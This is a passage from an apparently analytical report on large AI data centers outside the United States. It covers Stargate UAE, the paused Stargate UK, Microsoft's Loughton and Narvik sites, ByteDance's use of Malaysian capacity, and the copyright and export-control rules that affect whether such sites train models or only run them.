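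OpenAI had been more hopeful the week before, when it told Reuters that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" needed to achieve the UAE's vision for AI. It did not mention a lease or the cluster. Its statement is compatible with the Journal's report, because G42 can finish the buildings while OpenAI has yet to commit to renting them.

The first phase of the campus apparently no longer uses the name Stargate, according to a Bloomberg article that الاقتصادية published in Arabic as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). OpenAI had cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites and dropped the brand from newer projects, so the change may reflect a general policy. It would also suit a developer that wanted to offer the buildings to other tenants, and G42 was already looking for some. Its executive Al Kaissi said the company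 was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining 4 gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

Khazna told Bloomberg that it had seen no slowdown in demand or in customers' confidence. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, was less sure. He said that Gulf funds can build data centers and supply the electricity, but that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become high-tech real estate without servers.

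### What is running in December 2026

OpenAI already runs inference in the UAE. It began storing customers' data there in November 2025 and later added "inference residency" for organizations that use the business and education versions of ChatGPT, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. OpenAI uses the term to mean that chips in a customer's own region process that customer's content.

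OpenAI offers inference residency for ChatGPT in only three regions: the United States, Europe and the UAE. In the UAE, it covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna but not image generation. An apparently older version of OpenAI's list of models covered there includes only GPT-5.2, so the company has been sending newer models to the country. Because running a model requires having its weights on site, there must now be a copy of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained in Texas, in the UAE.

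On November 2, 2026, during a visit by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's state news agency described them in a text carried as Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026):

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, on "in-country inference infrastructure".
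- The government of Abu Dhabi is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
- Mubadala, a state investment company, will use AI to analyze investments and assess risks.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to spread its models in government, business and education.

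All four concern the use of finished models. The ADNOC deal comes closest to training, because the partners will combine OpenAI's models with the oil company's industrial data (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). They could do this by letting the models read the data while answering, or by adjusting some of the models' weights. Even adjusting weights would be much less work than training a frontier model. The first application is planning the development of oil and gas fields, which ADNOC hopes to do in hours instead of months. The companies have not disclosed the value of the deal or when the system will start.

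The government project is already in use for food imports. It runs on chips in UAE data centers through OpenAI's local inference service, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Neither that article nor the state news agency names the data centers. G42 will supply the computing for ADNOC, also at an unnamed location. The agency's account of the four agreements does not mention Stargate UAE or a lease. The agreements show that OpenAI still wants Emirati customers. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion at the time, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. But OpenAI could serve the Emirati customers with far fewer than 100,000 chips.

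The new cluster is behind its builders' schedule. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June, the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September, Khazna was still aiming for the fourth quarter.

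No company appears to have announced an opening by December 5. On November 18 Epoch AI listed the site's current capacity as zero and projected that both buildings would be running on December 1. It could not confirm the capacity or the date because it had no satellite image less than a year old. OpenAI was already selling inference in the UAE before December 1, so that inference most likely runs in other data centers. If the first 200 megawatts come online in December, OpenAI may not be the first user, because nobody has reported that it has signed the lease.

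## Stargate UK and Microsoft's supercomputer in Loughton

OpenAI and Microsoft each announced a large AI project in Britain in September 2025, around the time of President Trump's state visit. OpenAI planned to use its project, Stargate UK, to run its models for British users with sensitive data. Microsoft planned to rent more than 23,000 chips at a data center in Loughton, northeast of London. OpenAI paused its project in April 2026, and Microsoft left Loughton in October. Stargate UK is still useful evidence about foreign sites, because OpenAI said what work it would do there and why it had to be done in Britain.

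### OpenAI's plan

*Introducing Stargate UK* (OpenAI, 2025) says the project would let OpenAI's models run on computing power in the UK, particularly for uses "where jurisdiction matters". It lists public services, research projects, national security partnerships and regulated industries such as finance. Some of these customers may not be allowed to send their data abroad, or may not want to. *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that the project would have let them use OpenAI's models without routing data through American data centers.

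These uses are inference. Only "research projects" is ambiguous, and in a list of customers' uses it most likely means scientists working with finished models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) describes Stargate as a whole as a plan for both running and training models, but in its British announcement OpenAI neither mentioned training nor ruled it out.

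OpenAI's partners were Nvidia, which would supply the chips, and Nscale, a British neocloud (a newer company that builds AI data centers and rents out the chips). Nscale was once part of Arkon Energy, which provided infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining, according to an article quoted by Lockwood. The project was to use several sites. OpenAI named one, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, and The Next Web also names Blyth, farther up the coast. Both are in an AI Growth Zone, an area the government has chosen for data centers.

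OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Offtake is a customer's commitment to rent capacity, so OpenAI had promised only to consider making one. If the chips were Nvidia's Blackwell model, 8,000 would equal about 20,000 H100s, enough for 1,250 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, and 31,000 could hold about 4,800. This seems a reasonable size for a service aimed at government departments and banks.

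### The pause

On April 9, 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK. It told reporters it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". British industrial electricity prices are more than four times those in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web.

British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced Stargate UK, so the price alone does not explain why the company paused the project seven months later. Bloomberg Law linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in its spending before a stock market listing. That explanation better fits the timing and what OpenAI did elsewhere. In March, OpenAI and Oracle reportedly dropped an expansion of the Abilene campus amid concerns about financing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, and in September OpenAI had still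 not signed its lease in Abu Dhabi.

The savings would have been small, though. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, the first 8,000 chips and their buildings would cost around $600 million. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, and it would have rented the capacity rather than bought it. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company that wanted to trim its commitments before a listing might well start with a country where power is expensive and it had not yet signed for anything.

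The British government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI. OpenAI has described the project as paused, but AFP reported in October that the company had withdrawn from the partnership (BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026)). OpenAI does not appear to have announced a restart since.

In February 2026, two months before it paused Stargate UK, OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. When it paused the project, it told ITPro that it was still investing in talent there and would keep its commitments to help bring AI into public services.

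A research hub does not need a large data center nearby. A researcher in London can write code, start an experiment on a cluster in Texas and read the results over an ordinary internet connection. The training data and the weights can stay in Texas. People in Britain may therefore help develop OpenAI's next models, but the hub does not show that OpenAI will train any of them there.

### Loughton

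Microsoft's project was also with Nscale, which was to build the data center and lease its computing capacity to Microsoft. The plan was for 23,040 Nvidia Blackwell chips by the first quarter of 2027, drawing 50 megawatts, with room to expand to 90, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. The project would have cost about £2 billion, according to a July report quoted in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026).

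Politicians and companies described the site in ways that leave its purpose unclear. Microsoft planned it as Britain's largest supercomputer, which may suggest one enormous job such as a training run. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called it the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", which sounds more like a service for British users. When Microsoft left, the comments AFP quoted were about the contract, not the work the company had planned. A cloud company can use such a site for its own products or rent it to customers, who can train models there.

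The site's size is more informative. The table's estimates of the largest possible training run use the same method as for Stargate UAE. They are based on Blackwell chips throughout, at about 2 kilowatts each unless a company or Epoch AI has given a power figure.

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, first stage | 8,000 | 20,000 | 16 | 0.09 × 10²⁷ |
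| Stargate UK, possible later size | 31,000 | 78,000 | 62 | 0.36 × 10²⁷ |
| Loughton, first stage | 23,040 | 58,000 | 50 | 0.27 × 10²⁷ |
| Abilene, November 2026 | About 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than four times what Loughton could have performed. Together, the two British projects would have had 54,000 chips and about an eighth of Abilene's current computing capacity. Loughton would have been too small for frontier pretraining unless Microsoft linked it to much larger sites, but it could have been used for smaller models, experiments and rollouts.

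Nscale could not get electricity for the site. The July report had already said that the site lacked the power supply to start operating, and in early October *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the wait would last years. On October 18 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had terminated its agreement with Nscale. Grid officials had told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s, according to Reuters' account of the Telegraph story (KSL's *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports*).

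The Telegraph did not say why Microsoft had left, though the lack of power is an obvious reason. Microsoft confirmed its exit the next day and said the decision concerned a single site. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was still committed to Loughton and looking for other power sources. Its other contracts with Microsoft, for sites in Texas, Portugal and Norway, remain in place.

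The problem goes well beyond Loughton. Requests to connect to the British grid rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and data centers accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts of the June total, according to The Next Web. A developer can put up a building in 18 to 24 months, but a connection takes three to eight years.

Expensive or unavailable electricity hinders inference as much as training. A company that plans only to run finished models still needs a working site, and it cannot serve customers from Texas if they require processing in Britain. Copyright law, however, can treat a site that trains models quite differently from one that only runs them.

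### Where the copying happens

British copyright law covers copying done in Britain. A developer that trains a model usually copies many works, since it has to download, store and process them on its chips. Britain has an exception for computer analysis of texts and data, but it covers only non-commercial research. A company that trained a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed books or photographs would therefore risk a lawsuit there. If it did the same copying in another country, that country's law would apply.

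The main test so far is the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had downloaded and stored datasets containing Getty's pictures in Britain while developing the model. Stability denied doing so there, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Getty eventually accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, and dropped the claim during closing arguments.

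So a company can have its headquarters in London and still train its models outside the reach of British copyright law, as long as the copying happens abroad. The court never decided whether training in Britain would have been legal. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, had words added to her order to show that Getty had abandoned the claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

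### Whether weights are a copy

Getty's second argument matters more for a site like Stargate UK. Under British law, importing an "infringing copy" of a work can be an infringement if the importer knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have done so, because the process involved copying Getty's pictures, and that importing the finished model was therefore unlawful wherever Stability had trained it.

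If the court had agreed, training abroad would no longer have protected developers who wanted to run their models in Britain, because an inference site there has to import the weights.

On November 4, 2025, the court held that an "article" need not be a physical object, so model weights can count as one. That helped Getty, but the court also held that an infringing copy must contain the work or must have contained it at some point. Stable Diffusion's weights never contained Getty's pictures, because the training process adjusted the weights in response to the pictures but did not store the pictures.

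The judge drew on an expert witness's size comparison, quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025). A dataset used to train the model takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. The weights are thus about 64,000 times smaller, far too small to hold all the pictures.

This shows that a model cannot store everything it was trained on, but models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data almost exactly. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* notes that some critics argue such a model does store the work in a practical sense. Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures, so the British court did not have to deal with a model that had memorized particular works, and its ruling may not protect a language model that can reproduce a book. A week later,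 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics, and that the lyrics were therefore reproduced in the models themselves.

According to A&O Shearman, developers can use foreign-trained models in Britain without infringing copyright there, as long as the models do not store or reproduce protected works. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes, more critically, that companies can escape British copyright law by training abroad. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to train in another country and bring only the weights to Britain.

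That reason may not last, because in December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the question before. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and there appears to be no decision yet. Because Getty abandoned its training claims, the appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain is legal.

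A win for Getty would mostly affect inference. Developers who had trained on unlicensed works could face claims for putting the weights on British servers, although a court might still have to decide whether the training would have been illegal if done in Britain. This would give them a new reason to serve British users from data centers abroad, so that the weights never enter the country. Doing so would hurt customers who need their data processed in Britain.

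Parliament could also change the rules. The government had favored a broad exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and by April 2026 the government had put off any legislation, according to The Next Web.

### What OpenAI meant by "regulation"

The Next Web took "regulation" in OpenAI's statement to mean copyright. It argued that a data center in Britain would create legal jurisdiction there. If Britain later adopted stricter rules on training data than the United States, OpenAI could then face costs or lawsuits that it would avoid by not building there. OpenAI's published statement does not mention copyright.

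There are good reasons to doubt this reading. Stargate UK was for running models, and the High Court had ruled five months before the pause in favor of a developer that trained its model abroad and offered it in Britain. A future law could also apply to any company that sells AI services in the country, wherever its servers are. Such a law would affect OpenAI with or without a data center there, because Britain is among its five largest markets for paid subscriptions.

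Getty's appeal is the part of the copyright dispute most likely to have worried OpenAI, since it could make the weights at an inference site unlawful. The timing also fits, because the judge granted permission to appeal after Stargate UK was announced and before it was paused. But OpenAI mentioned regulation alongside energy costs, as a condition for "long-term infrastructure investment", so it could just as easily have meant planning rules or the process for getting a grid connection, which had already become a serious problem for Nscale's other British site.

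If OpenAI was referring to the rules on training data, it presumably wanted the option of training models in Britain one day. It had not mentioned that when it announced the project.

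## The Narvik data center in Norway, from OpenAI to Microsoft

Nscale, the builder of both failed British projects, has had more success near Narvik, where electricity is cheap and plentiful. It advertised the site as suitable for training frontier models, which the builders in Britain and Abu Dhabi do not appear to have done. OpenAI was expected to be the first customer but never signed a contract, and Microsoft has rented the capacity instead. Nothing is running there yet, but Microsoft says the site will serve its cloud customers in Europe.

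### Three descriptions of one project

OpenAI, Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, announced Stargate Norway on July 31, 2025. They planned a 230-megawatt data center in Narvik, with another 290 megawatts to follow, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Hydropower would supply the electricity. Power prices in the area are well below the European average because local demand is low and there are too few transmission lines to send much of the power elsewhere.

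The partners described the site's work differently. In the joint release, Nscale (2025) and its partners said it would handle "sovereign AI workloads across Europe", which could mean either training or inference. *Stargate Norway*, a blog post about two weeks later by Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, says the company designed the facility for "frontier model training, fine-tuning and low-latency inference". Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model for a particular use. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* doesn't name any workload and says only that OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to rent more later.

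Payne's list covers almost everything an AI data center can do. Nscale describes its whole business in nearly the same words. The standard company description at the end of the joint release mentions "AI training, fine-tuning, and inferencing workloads". Payne was probably advertising the site to any potential customer. As the builder, he could vouch for its design but not for how a tenant would use it.

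Nscale and Aker had also committed only about $1 billion, for a first phase of 20 megawatts, less than a tenth of the planned capacity. They said the site could grow tenfold as they secured customer contracts, so a large cluster depended on finding a large tenant.

### Room for a frontier training run

The planned site would have been big enough to train a frontier model. The plan was for 230 megawatts and 100,000 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip, which fits Nvidia's Blackwell generation with some allowance for cooling. That many Blackwell chips would match the first stage of Stargate UAE and could train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in about three months.

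Cheap power makes the site suitable for training, and its distance from users is acceptable for inference. London is about 1,300 miles away, so light in a direct fiber would take around 10 milliseconds each way, a delay few chatbot users would notice.

OpenAI wanted only about half of the 230 megawatts, according to a CNBC report summarized by Quartz (2026). Half the site would have held some 50,000 Blackwell chips. By September 2026, OpenAI was using more than twice as many for a single training run in Texas. Even if it had signed a lease, OpenAI could not have done a run of that size at Narvik in the same time without using the rest of the campus or linking to another one.

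### The change of tenant

Seven weeks after the launch of Stargate Norway, Microsoft signed a binding five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion, with the first deliveries in 2026, according to a stock exchange notice of September 17, 2025 (Aker, 2025). The research firm Sacra estimates that the contract covers 52,000 chips, about half the planned total. That would have left roughly the half that OpenAI wanted.

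OpenAI's position remained much vaguer than Microsoft's. When Nscale and Aker completed their joint venture in October, Aker (2025) listed an "off-take agreement with Microsoft" but only a "project with OpenAI". In November, however, *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative* (Eidum, 2025), an article for the Arctic University of Norway, named both companies as key clients.

On April 14, 2026, five days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional chips at Narvik in 2027. The chips would come from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell. OpenAI had been in talks about the site but had not reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

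"We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, adding that it would get computing capacity there through Microsoft. OpenAI had already promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and renting through Microsoft would count toward that sum, according to Quartz, whereas a separate lease with Nscale would have been a new expense.

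Within a week of citing energy costs for its pause in Britain, OpenAI had lost its chance of a direct lease at Narvik, which has some of the cheapest power in Europe. This makes energy costs a less convincing explanation for the British pause. OpenAI declined to comment when ITPro asked whether energy or regulation had also been a problem in Norway. A wish to avoid new commitments would explain both decisions, although OpenAI and Nscale may have failed to agree on a price for Narvik.

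In April OpenAI was still discussing the Norwegian capacity with Microsoft, according to Digital Today. Neither company appears to have announced a deal for it since.

### What Microsoft plans to run

Microsoft has said whom the site will serve but not which models or products it will run. *The port town in Norway emerging as an AI hub* (Welsch, 2025), Microsoft's own article on the project, describes Narvik as an addition to its European cloud for businesses and the public sector. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, promised these customers "the latest and most advanced AI services". In April 2026 he linked the additional chips to growing demand in Europe. According to Eidum, Kristine Dahl Steidel, the head of Microsoft Norway, said at a ceremony in Narvik that the company also wanted to be able to store data in Norway.

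Services, European demand and local storage all suggest that Microsoft will use Narvik for inference. It could use the chips for Copilot, its AI assistant, for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud, or for its own models. But Microsoft's cloud customers can also train models, and OpenAI would be one of those customers at Narvik. OpenAI said it would use Microsoft's capacity in Norway "just as we already do in other parts of the world". Those other places probably include the Fairwater sites, which Microsoft built for training. If OpenAI does get chips at Narvik, it could use them to answer users in Europe or to produce rollouts for its next model. Microsoft's public description of the site would fit both uses.

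Pretraining a leading model at Narvik is less likely, because both companies have better places for it. Epoch AI's projections for the later buildings at Stargate UAE imply about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At the same ratio, Narvik would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents if all 230 megawatts went to computing equipment, which is a generous assumption. That would be enough for a 90-day training run about twice the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Abilene already has twice Narvik's estimated capacity, and Microsoft plans to have nine times as much as Narvik at Fairwater Wisconsin by mid-2028.

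OpenAI had never said that it would train models at Narvik, so its failure to sign does not show that it moved a training run elsewhere. But no developer has publicly announced a training run there, despite the cheap power, a suitable design and a builder eager to host training. Nscale's largest contract with a frontier developer is for a gas-powered campus in West Virginia, so cheap hydropower was not essential to winning it. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale up to about $44.6 billion for computing. That is seven times the value of Microsoft's first Narvik contract. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it will train models in West Virginia.

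The change of tenant at Narvik did not require a different kind of building. Training and inference can use the same chips, power supply and liquid cooling, and the tenant's software determines which one a rack is doing. The main exception is the network between the racks, because pretraining needs fast links across the whole site. A tenant with such a network can switch freely between training and inference, while a tenant with a cheaper one could still produce rollouts but would have to upgrade before a large pretraining run. Nscale and Microsoft do not appear to have said which kind of network Narvik will have.

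Microsoft has also influenced the choice of chips and the schedule. Nscale postponed completion from the end of 2026 to install Vera Rubin chips, which it called a "deliberate decision made jointly with Microsoft", according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. Nscale had an interest in making a delay sound deliberate, but a tenant renting for five years would also have good reason to wait for faster chips.

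### Under construction

Nscale already runs a 30-megawatt data center at Glomfjord, farther south in Norway, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Norway's digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone at Narvik in November 2025, and Nscale expects to start operating there in 2027, according to Mehammer's *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap* (2026).

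The building contracts reported so far cover less than half of the planned capacity. By September 2026, the construction company Hent had agreed to build three buildings totaling 100 megawatts, which it plans to finish in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). The article still called OpenAI the data center's customer, although Microsoft had taken over the capacity nearly five months earlier.

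In May 2026 a group of banks and Norway's state export credit agency committed $790 million toward the rest of the project, with an option to double the sum and add 115 megawatts. Nscale will need much more money for its other sites. Dina reported that the company had $5.5 billion of debt at the end of September and had warned investors that it would need more capital.

Nscale also depends heavily on Microsoft at Narvik. Since taking over OpenAI's share, Microsoft has left the Loughton project and turned down an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site, according to a Financial Times report cited in Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026). There is no report that Microsoft plans to leave Narvik, where power is available and Nscale has a binding contract. If it did leave, Nscale would have to find a new customer for the chips, and what the site is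 used for could change again.

### The promised local access

In the joint release on the original plan, Nscale and its partners said that Nscale and Aker would offer "priority access" to Norway's AI ecosystem, so that start-ups and researchers could use the chips. OpenAI was more cautious, writing that the two companies would "work to provide" priority access. The partners expected to make surplus capacity available to companies and public bodies in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. They did not set aside a number of chips, name a price or explain who would qualify for priority access.

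Nscale does not appear to have announced any such access since. In March 2026, it absorbed the joint venture that was to own the site, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. The April announcement of Microsoft's expansion does not mention priority access. If Microsoft's two contracts together fill the 230 megawatts, as the reported figures suggest, there will be little surplus to share. Norwegian start-ups could still rent computing through Microsoft's cloud, but so could Microsoft's customers in other countries.

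The joint venture promised the Arctic University of Norway 100 million kroner, about $10 million, over ten years from January 2026. The university is using the money to set up an innovation center in Narvik and a research center for AI. Eidum calls this the university's largest agreement with a private company. The funding averages about $1 million a year, compared with more than $1.2 billion a year for Microsoft's first contract for the site. The innovation center's tasks include helping people get access to advanced technology, but the published terms do not reserve any of the data center's chips for the university.

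In July 2026, Nscale and the local power company Nordkraft set up a joint company, Nordscale Operations, to manage the data center's facilities. Nscale (2026) said the new company would create long-term jobs around Narvik.

Later construction might provide more computing capacity for Norwegian users. Besides the possible 290-megawatt expansion, Nscale has applied for grid connections for a 1-gigawatt data center in Helgeland, farther south, and a 140-megawatt one elsewhere in the municipality of Narvik, according to Fenstad. Both applications are still in the national grid operator's queue.

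## Large AI data centers in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, India and France

Chinese companies train some of their best models in rented data centers in Southeast Asia, which shows that large-scale training abroad is practical. No American lab is publicly known to have done the main training of a recent frontier model outside the United States. American companies have announced projects in Saudi Arabia and India that would be large enough for such training, but have mostly described them as a way to serve users. Plans in France include a gigawatt campus and a smaller site where the French company Mistral intends to train its own models.

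### The campus in Johor

The DayOne Nusajaya data center campus is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a strait from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus has 473 megawatts of IT power, twice what Nscale plans at Narvik, and computing capacity equivalent to 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On November 27, 2026, it ranked fifth by power among the sites Epoch AI tracks and was the only one in the top five outside the United States. By November 30, Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio had replaced it in fifth place.

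About half of the estimate is an assumption. Six of the ten buildings looked complete by early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates they have 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100-equivalents. The other four still had construction work around the edges in April. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, so it counted them as running from October.

Even the first six buildings could in principle train a frontier model. By the earlier formula, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. All ten could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ in the same time. Both figures assume that one developer has all the chips and that a fast network joins the buildings. Epoch AI notes that the buildings at the sites it tracks may or may not be networked together.

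DayOne, the Singapore company that runs the campus, supplies space, electricity and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. DayOne began in 2022 as the overseas arm of GDS, a Shanghai data center company. GDS has since reduced its stake to about a fifth, though William Huang chairs both companies, according to Cole (2026), in *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO*.

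Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown. When DayOne filed to sell shares in New York, it disclosed that a company with a leading short-video platform had provided 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that The Information identified this customer as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Malaysia is DayOne's largest market in the region, so ByteDance is probably the largest user of Nusajaya too. Oracle is DayOne's second-largest customer, with about 15 percent of revenue, but it rents out computing capacity, so this does not show who ultimately uses the chips.

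It is less clear what ByteDance does there. It has committed to rent 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland to deliver video and process online shopping, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), which does not list training AI models among the uses. If that description is accurate for Nusajaya, Epoch AI may have overestimated the site's AI capacity, because its method starts from cooling equipment, which ordinary servers also need. But ByteDance also uses AI to recommend and generate videos, so delivering video could involve a good deal of inference.

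The evidence for training comes from a November 2025 Financial Times report, which The Irish Times published as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge of the matter said that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The report describes these models, Doubao and Qwen, as among the best in the world. It does not name the data centers, so the link between Nusajaya and any particular training run is an inference from the site's size and its likely main tenant.

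### Why Chinese companies train abroad

China has more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, compared with about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific and 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But Chinese developers lack the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022, and in April 2025 it moved to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The two people told the Financial Times that training abroad then increased steadily.

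The arrangement was legal at the time. A company from outside China owned and operated the data center, and the Chinese developer leased capacity in it. The developer's engineers could control the training run from China and copy the finished weights back there.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception. It had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the restrictions took effect and trained its models in China. Other developers also had reasons to do some of their training there. Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to fine-tune models on a client's records in China.

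Chinese companies were increasingly using Chinese-made chips for inference, according to The Irish Times. They sent their most demanding training abroad and could do more of their inference at home, although they also used Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China. American companies have described nearly the reverse for their foreign sites.

The Chinese company ByteDance also rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway from Nscale and accounted for nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, a hundredth of the estimate for Nusajaya. They are far too few to pretrain a frontier model, but ByteDance could have used them for experiments or to serve European users.

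In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries (BIS 2026). Advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments of these chips to Malaysia also need a license, unless the user is an American company or belongs to one.

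Investors in Johor reacted quickly. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports a property consultant there saying that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian data center project expected that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one anonymous person's guess, but the source gave a plausible reason. Operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, to fix the price, and had set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

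DayOne has some protection because its customers generally sign for 10 to 15 years and must pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. In October, a month before the rule, seven banks doubled its financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion), according to Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*.

American companies may take up some of the space. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google were already leading the next expansion of AI capacity in Malaysia. The new rule makes it easier for them to import chips than for most of their competitors. They would have less reason than ByteDance to train models there, because they can use the same chips at home.

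### American projects in Saudi Arabia and India

Four announced projects with American tenants would be large enough for frontier training if built to their full planned size. The power figure for Amazon's project is an estimate based on 2 kilowatts per chip.

| Project | Builder | Tenant | Planned power | Stated use | Stage at latest announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI site, Saudi Arabia | Humain | xAI, now SpaceXAI | At least 500 megawatts | Running Grok across the country | Framework agreement, November 2025 |
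| AI Zone, Riyadh | Humain and Amazon | Amazon's cloud | About 300 megawatts | Cloud services | Deal announced, November 2025 |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google, Adani and Airtel | Google | About 1 gigawatt | AI and cloud services in India and abroad | Spending planned for 2026 to 2030 |
| Tata data centers, India | Tata Consultancy Services | OpenAI | 100 megawatts, possibly 1 gigawatt | Running OpenAI's models in India | Agreement, February 2026 |

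Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Elon Musk was in Washington with Nvidia's chief executive on November 19, 2025, when he announced the xAI data center in Saudi Arabia, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). If all 500 megawatts powered Blackwell chips and their servers, the site would have about 625,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the estimate for Nusajaya. That would be enough for a training run more than twice the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

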